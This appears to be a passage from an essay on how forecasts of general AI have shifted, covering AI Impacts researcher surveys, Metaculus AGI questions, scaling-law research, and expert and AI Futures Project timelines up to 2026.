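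The surveys give more support to his claim that no sign short of AGI would bring agreement. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have greatly changed the typical researcher's forecast, but researchers were still divided in 2023. Although the band of uncertainty around the average was narrower that year, Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and say that individual predictions had not converged. Among those who answered in years, the middle 70% put an even chance of HLMI anywhere from 7 to 50 years away.

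### Grading the milestones

AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or beating people at particular games. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of them and called the 2016 panel's overall view of progress "just right". By his count, the panel was too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one fell outside its forecast intervals. The panel correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

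The 2022 panel did much worse. Its median dates were too late for all nine milestones that had happened by June 2023, and eight of the nine happened outside its intervals. Three had happened before the survey began. For example, the panel did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT achieved five more within four months of the survey's end, including answering factual questions that are easy to look up and explaining a computer's moves in a game. The panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

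Alexander's counts exaggerate the contrast between the panels. None of the 2022 medians fell before 2024, so by June 2023 events could have shown that a median was too late, but not that it was too early. The intervals give a fairer test. According to Alexander, the panel gave each milestone less than a 10% chance of arriving before its interval began. Excluding the three milestones already reached, there were 29, so a calibrated panel should have seen at most about three arrive that early. At least five did. That is a poor result, but ChatGPT accounted for most or all of these early arrivals, so they may reflect one large surprise rather than several separate errors.

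The grades for the 2016 panel are uncertain as well. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The panel's one missed interval was for the video game Angry Birds, which perhaps no such lab had seriously tried. Alexander also counts transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved in the first of two tables but not in the second. Counting them as achieved in both would have given the 2022 panel two more forecasts that were too late.

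Alexander suggested that researchers in both panels may have chosen a time span that sounded reasonable, such as six years for a problem that seems hard but manageable, regardless of the year in which they were asked. If the advance came in 2023, a forecast of six years would look prescient if made in 2016 but foolish if made in 2022. He compared this to Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away.

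Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had always predicted the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The 2016 answers on full automation of labor (FAOL) also look like rough impressions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on that survey, gives round medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

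But researchers had good reason to move some forecasts later. The 2016 panel had expected machines to fold laundry and beat the best StarCraft players by about 2021, and by Alexander's grading neither had happened. His explanation fits best where researchers postponed their forecasts for things machines could already do. It fits the HLMI date badly, since keeping it the same number of years away would have moved it from 2061 to 2067.

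### The mathematics milestones since 2023

When Alexander called the 2016 panel "just right", its forecasts for the hardest milestones could not yet be judged. The panel had expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90. This result came 26 years before the panel's date, although the model did not work under contest conditions.

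The panel forecast that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. AI passed that milestone by 2026. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million award. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

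The "just right" verdict therefore holds, at most, for milestones that the 2016 panel expected within about ten years. The panel expected only four of the 32 milestones to take longer, and AI has reached at least two of those decades early. These two misses are limited evidence against the panel's forecasts. Assuming a constant yearly chance of reaching each milestone, the panel's medians imply a probability of about 16% for the Putnam milestone by 2025 and 13% for the theorems milestone by 2026. The two results are also closely related, so they shouldn't be counted as independent misses.

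The 2022 panel did better on these questions. It brought the Putnam date forward to 2027 and the date for theorems to 2037, while moving most other milestones back. Both dates were still too late, but by about two years and eleven years instead of 26 and 40. Alexander had treated these large revisions as outliers when he calculated how far the dates had slipped, but they turned out to be among the panel's best changes.

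AI Impacts has since published a fourth round, conducted in late 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, which was 30 years away, consistent with Platt's Law. OpenAI announced its solution less than two years after the survey.

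Other experts came closer to predicting AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2025 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting the progress in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

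## Metaculus dates for general AI and the earlier warnings from scaling research

Metaculus provides a more continuous record of opinion than the surveys. Two of its questions have tracked general AI since 2020. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus averages these distributions, and the headline date is the median of the averaged distribution.

The average gives much more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus ranks each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 10% of forecasts carry almost 90% of the weight. The date can therefore move because new people have submitted forecasts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

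Alexander describes another Metaculus average, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and has done better on AI questions than the ordinary average. In a reply to Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the two averages' Brier scores, which are the mean squared errors of yes-or-no forecasts, so lower is better. A year before the questions resolved, the record-weighted average scored 0.107 and the ordinary one 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. The comparison covered only 13 AI questions, but it bears on the well-known AGI dates, which come from the ordinary average.

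### What a system has to do

The weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one system to pass four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest in which judges try to tell programs from people;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages;
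- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, who can also send images and audio. It must also average 90% on MMLU, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions.

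One awkward test can therefore move the forecast date. Language models have already scored above 90% on MMLU, so forecasts for the stricter question now depend heavily on robotics and on whether anyone stages a suitable Turing test. Even a very capable commercial model could fail the Turing test if a judge asked for something its maker forbids. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition as both too strict and too loose. The robot test could push the date to long after AI can do remote office work, but a system could also pass every test and still be unable to do most such jobs, because none of the tests involves a long project.

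Metaculus has also changed the rules of the stricter question. An older version, copied on the forecasting site Manifold as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject. Metaculus had dropped that condition by February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition used. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060, under tests similar to Metaculus's but without the robotics requirement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI able to cheaply replace human labor, or change the economy as deeply, would exist by 2070.

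### How the dates moved

By Alexander's account, the weaker date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, dropped sharply around April 2022, and then barely reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives a figure from the period of the rise. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* compares the dates in spring 2023 with those of about a year earlier. Together with copies of the Metaculus pages, they give this history:

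| When | Weaker question | Stricter question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2055 | not yet open | Alexander |
| After GPT-3 | 2033 | | Alexander |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | | 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
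| Early 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Writers who put the stricter date at 2030, 2031 or 2033 may therefore all be right, for different months.

The table supports Alexander on the weaker question, where most of the fall came before ChatGPT, but the expected wait still roughly halved between October 2022 and the following spring, from more than five years to less than three. On the stricter question, about a third of the 26-year fall came after October 2022, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably affected that forecast more than his account of the weaker question suggests.

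The Metaculus date for the weaker form of general AI has moved later since 2023. It was two to three years away in spring 2023 and still two years away in October 2025, although language models had improved greatly in between. The question's four tests are a likely reason, since an AI company has little to gain from showing that one system can pass them all.

### Slow updating and noise

Most commenters on Metaculus attributed the April 2022 drop in the forecast date for general AI to PaLM, the Google model that became the basis of Minerva. PaLM used much the same methods as GPT-3 with far more computing power, and its results suggested that scaling up was still improving performance. One forecaster wrote that Google could now improve its scores on any language benchmark just by adding processors. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari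 games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Another forecaster admitted that the new results had been predictable but said they "still remove uncertainty". Removing that uncertainty can justify only a modest change in the forecast. Suppose someone was 80% sure that scaling would keep working, and put the chance of AGI by some year at 60% if it did and 20% if it didn't. Her overall probability was 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Confirmation that scaling still works should raise it to 60%, which is too small a change to make the median more than a decade earlier unless the distribution is very flat.

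A forecaster generally shouldn't be able to predict which way her probability of AGI by a fixed year will move. If she says 30% today but expects to say 50% next year, she should say 50% now. Median dates are different, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest possible dates, which tends to push the median later. The median moves earlier only when news outweighs this effect.

One large move doesn't prove that forecasters were slow. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the chance that her probability ever climbs to *q* is at most *p*/*q*. Suppose that in early 2022 the stricter forecast implied a 15% chance of AGI by October 2031. A year later it implied 50%. Starting at 15%, a calibrated forecaster would reach 50% up to 30% of the time, so the rise could have been an ordinary surprise.

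Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence that forecasters updated too slowly, and the benchmark forecasts contain some. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too low.

The shift to a later date for the weaker form of general AI between 2020 and early 2022 looks more like noise. Alexander found almost no reason for it. The question had only about 20 forecasters at the beginning, and Metaculus weighted recent entries heavily, so a few people could move the date by years. One top-100 forecaster complained in 2022 that the crowd had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand".

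After early 2025, the median date on the stricter question moved three years later and then most of the way back. These changes look less dramatic as probabilities. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by April 2030. Interpolating between the published quartiles puts the chance by that month at about 33% in October 2025 and 44% in mid-2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, gave another reason for sudden moves. He said striking news prompts people to revisit and discuss old forecasts, and some then change their minds because of arguments they could have considered earlier. He returned to his own forecast on the question in April and May 2022, after two years without updating it.

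### Warnings from scaling research

The regularity that PaLM seemed to confirm had been public since January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model grows. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. For models with *N* parameters and ample training data, they found

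L(*N*) = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076.

Making a model ten times as large therefore multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, a reduction of about 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. A loss of 2.30 is as uncertain as a choice among e^2.30, or about ten, equally likely fragments. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.60, equivalent to a choice among about five.

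In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published in May 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen said he expected larger language models to gain further abilities. GPT-3 was in most respects GPT-2 made more than a hundred times larger, and it had learned to do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that a model can at first reduce its loss by learning spelling and grammar, but can then improve only by getting harder things right, such as who committed the murder in a detective story. He also thought companies could spend far more than the few million dollars that GPT-3 cost. The essay was a clear warning, but it gave few dates.

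Kokotajlo's story *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, made predictions year by year. He correctly predicted chatbots in 2022 that were fun to talk to but erratic, intense hype in 2023, and programs that chained many calls to a language model to do longer tasks. Some of his dates were too late. He expected models of about half a trillion parameters in 2023, but PaLM reached that size in April 2022, although it handled only text. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political territories by the middle of the decade, which has not happened to nearly the extent he described.

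OpenAI then used scaling laws to forecast GPT-4's performance before the model finished training. Its researchers fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, but found some other abilities harder to forecast.

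Researchers can forecast a model's loss accurately without knowing which tasks it will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can become much better at algebra while its loss barely changes. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes ten in a row about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. A scaling law also assumes that methods stay the same, so it could not have predicted Minerva's mathematics score.

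In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median was 2052, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Alexander counts four reasons for the change and attributes about one and a half of them to language models impressing her more than she expected. She had also lowered her bar for transformative AI and corrected other inputs, including the cost of computing, so only part of the 12-year shift reflects surprise at language models.

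In 2023 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models had surprised most experts, and that many academics had told her so privately. Some who had already used ChatGPT were still surprised by how well GPT-4 programmed and reasoned. She expected more surprises, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. She thought the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

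### Whether an alarm has sounded

In the week PaLM appeared, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, to campaign publicly. The post put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Its writer withdrew the call within days and apologized for being "rash", but kept the probability estimate. Some sympathetic replies had pointed out that the post contained no plan, and one reader feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed laws.

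The retraction partly fits Yudkowsky's thesis, because a person who raised the alarm soon felt a need to apologize. But fear of embarrassment doesn't explain the objection that there was no plan. That objection was a good one, since an alarm works partly because people already know how to respond.

In March 2023, when Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about two years, Leong suggested that this might be the fire alarm after all. Readers disagreed, even though many people on the forum worried about AI. One replied that the alarm had begun in 2017 or 2020 and was already "deafening" to some people. Another predicted no AGI for at least ten years, and a third thought Metaculus forecasts on the subject were no better than chance. Yudkowsky has not withdrawn his thesis, which he restated with Soares in 2025.

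### The dates in 2026

Expert forecasts for AGI remain decades apart. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply an even chance of AGI by roughly 2057.

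The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects a related milestone much sooner. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

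Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Their dates have sometimes moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

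Definitions explain only part of the gap between the two groups. An automated AI researcher would not need to do other office work, so it could arrive well before the panel's AGI. But Lifland and colleagues also gave at least a 35% chance before 2028 to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is a higher standard of ability than the panel's. The panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of recognized AGI by 2039. The panel's wording adds some delay, because the system must be on sale at a limited price and most panelists must agree that it qualifies. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR's estimate. Neither point plausibly accounts for a difference of more than a decade.

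Some people who take short timelines seriously also thought the November forecast went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that many of the people now changing their dates seemed to be making updates they should have made months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued instead that people were updating too quickly. He pointed out that METR had measured how much AI was speeding up AI research, and that people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that excels at everything else. They argue that other fields will need data that AI companies can't quickly collect.
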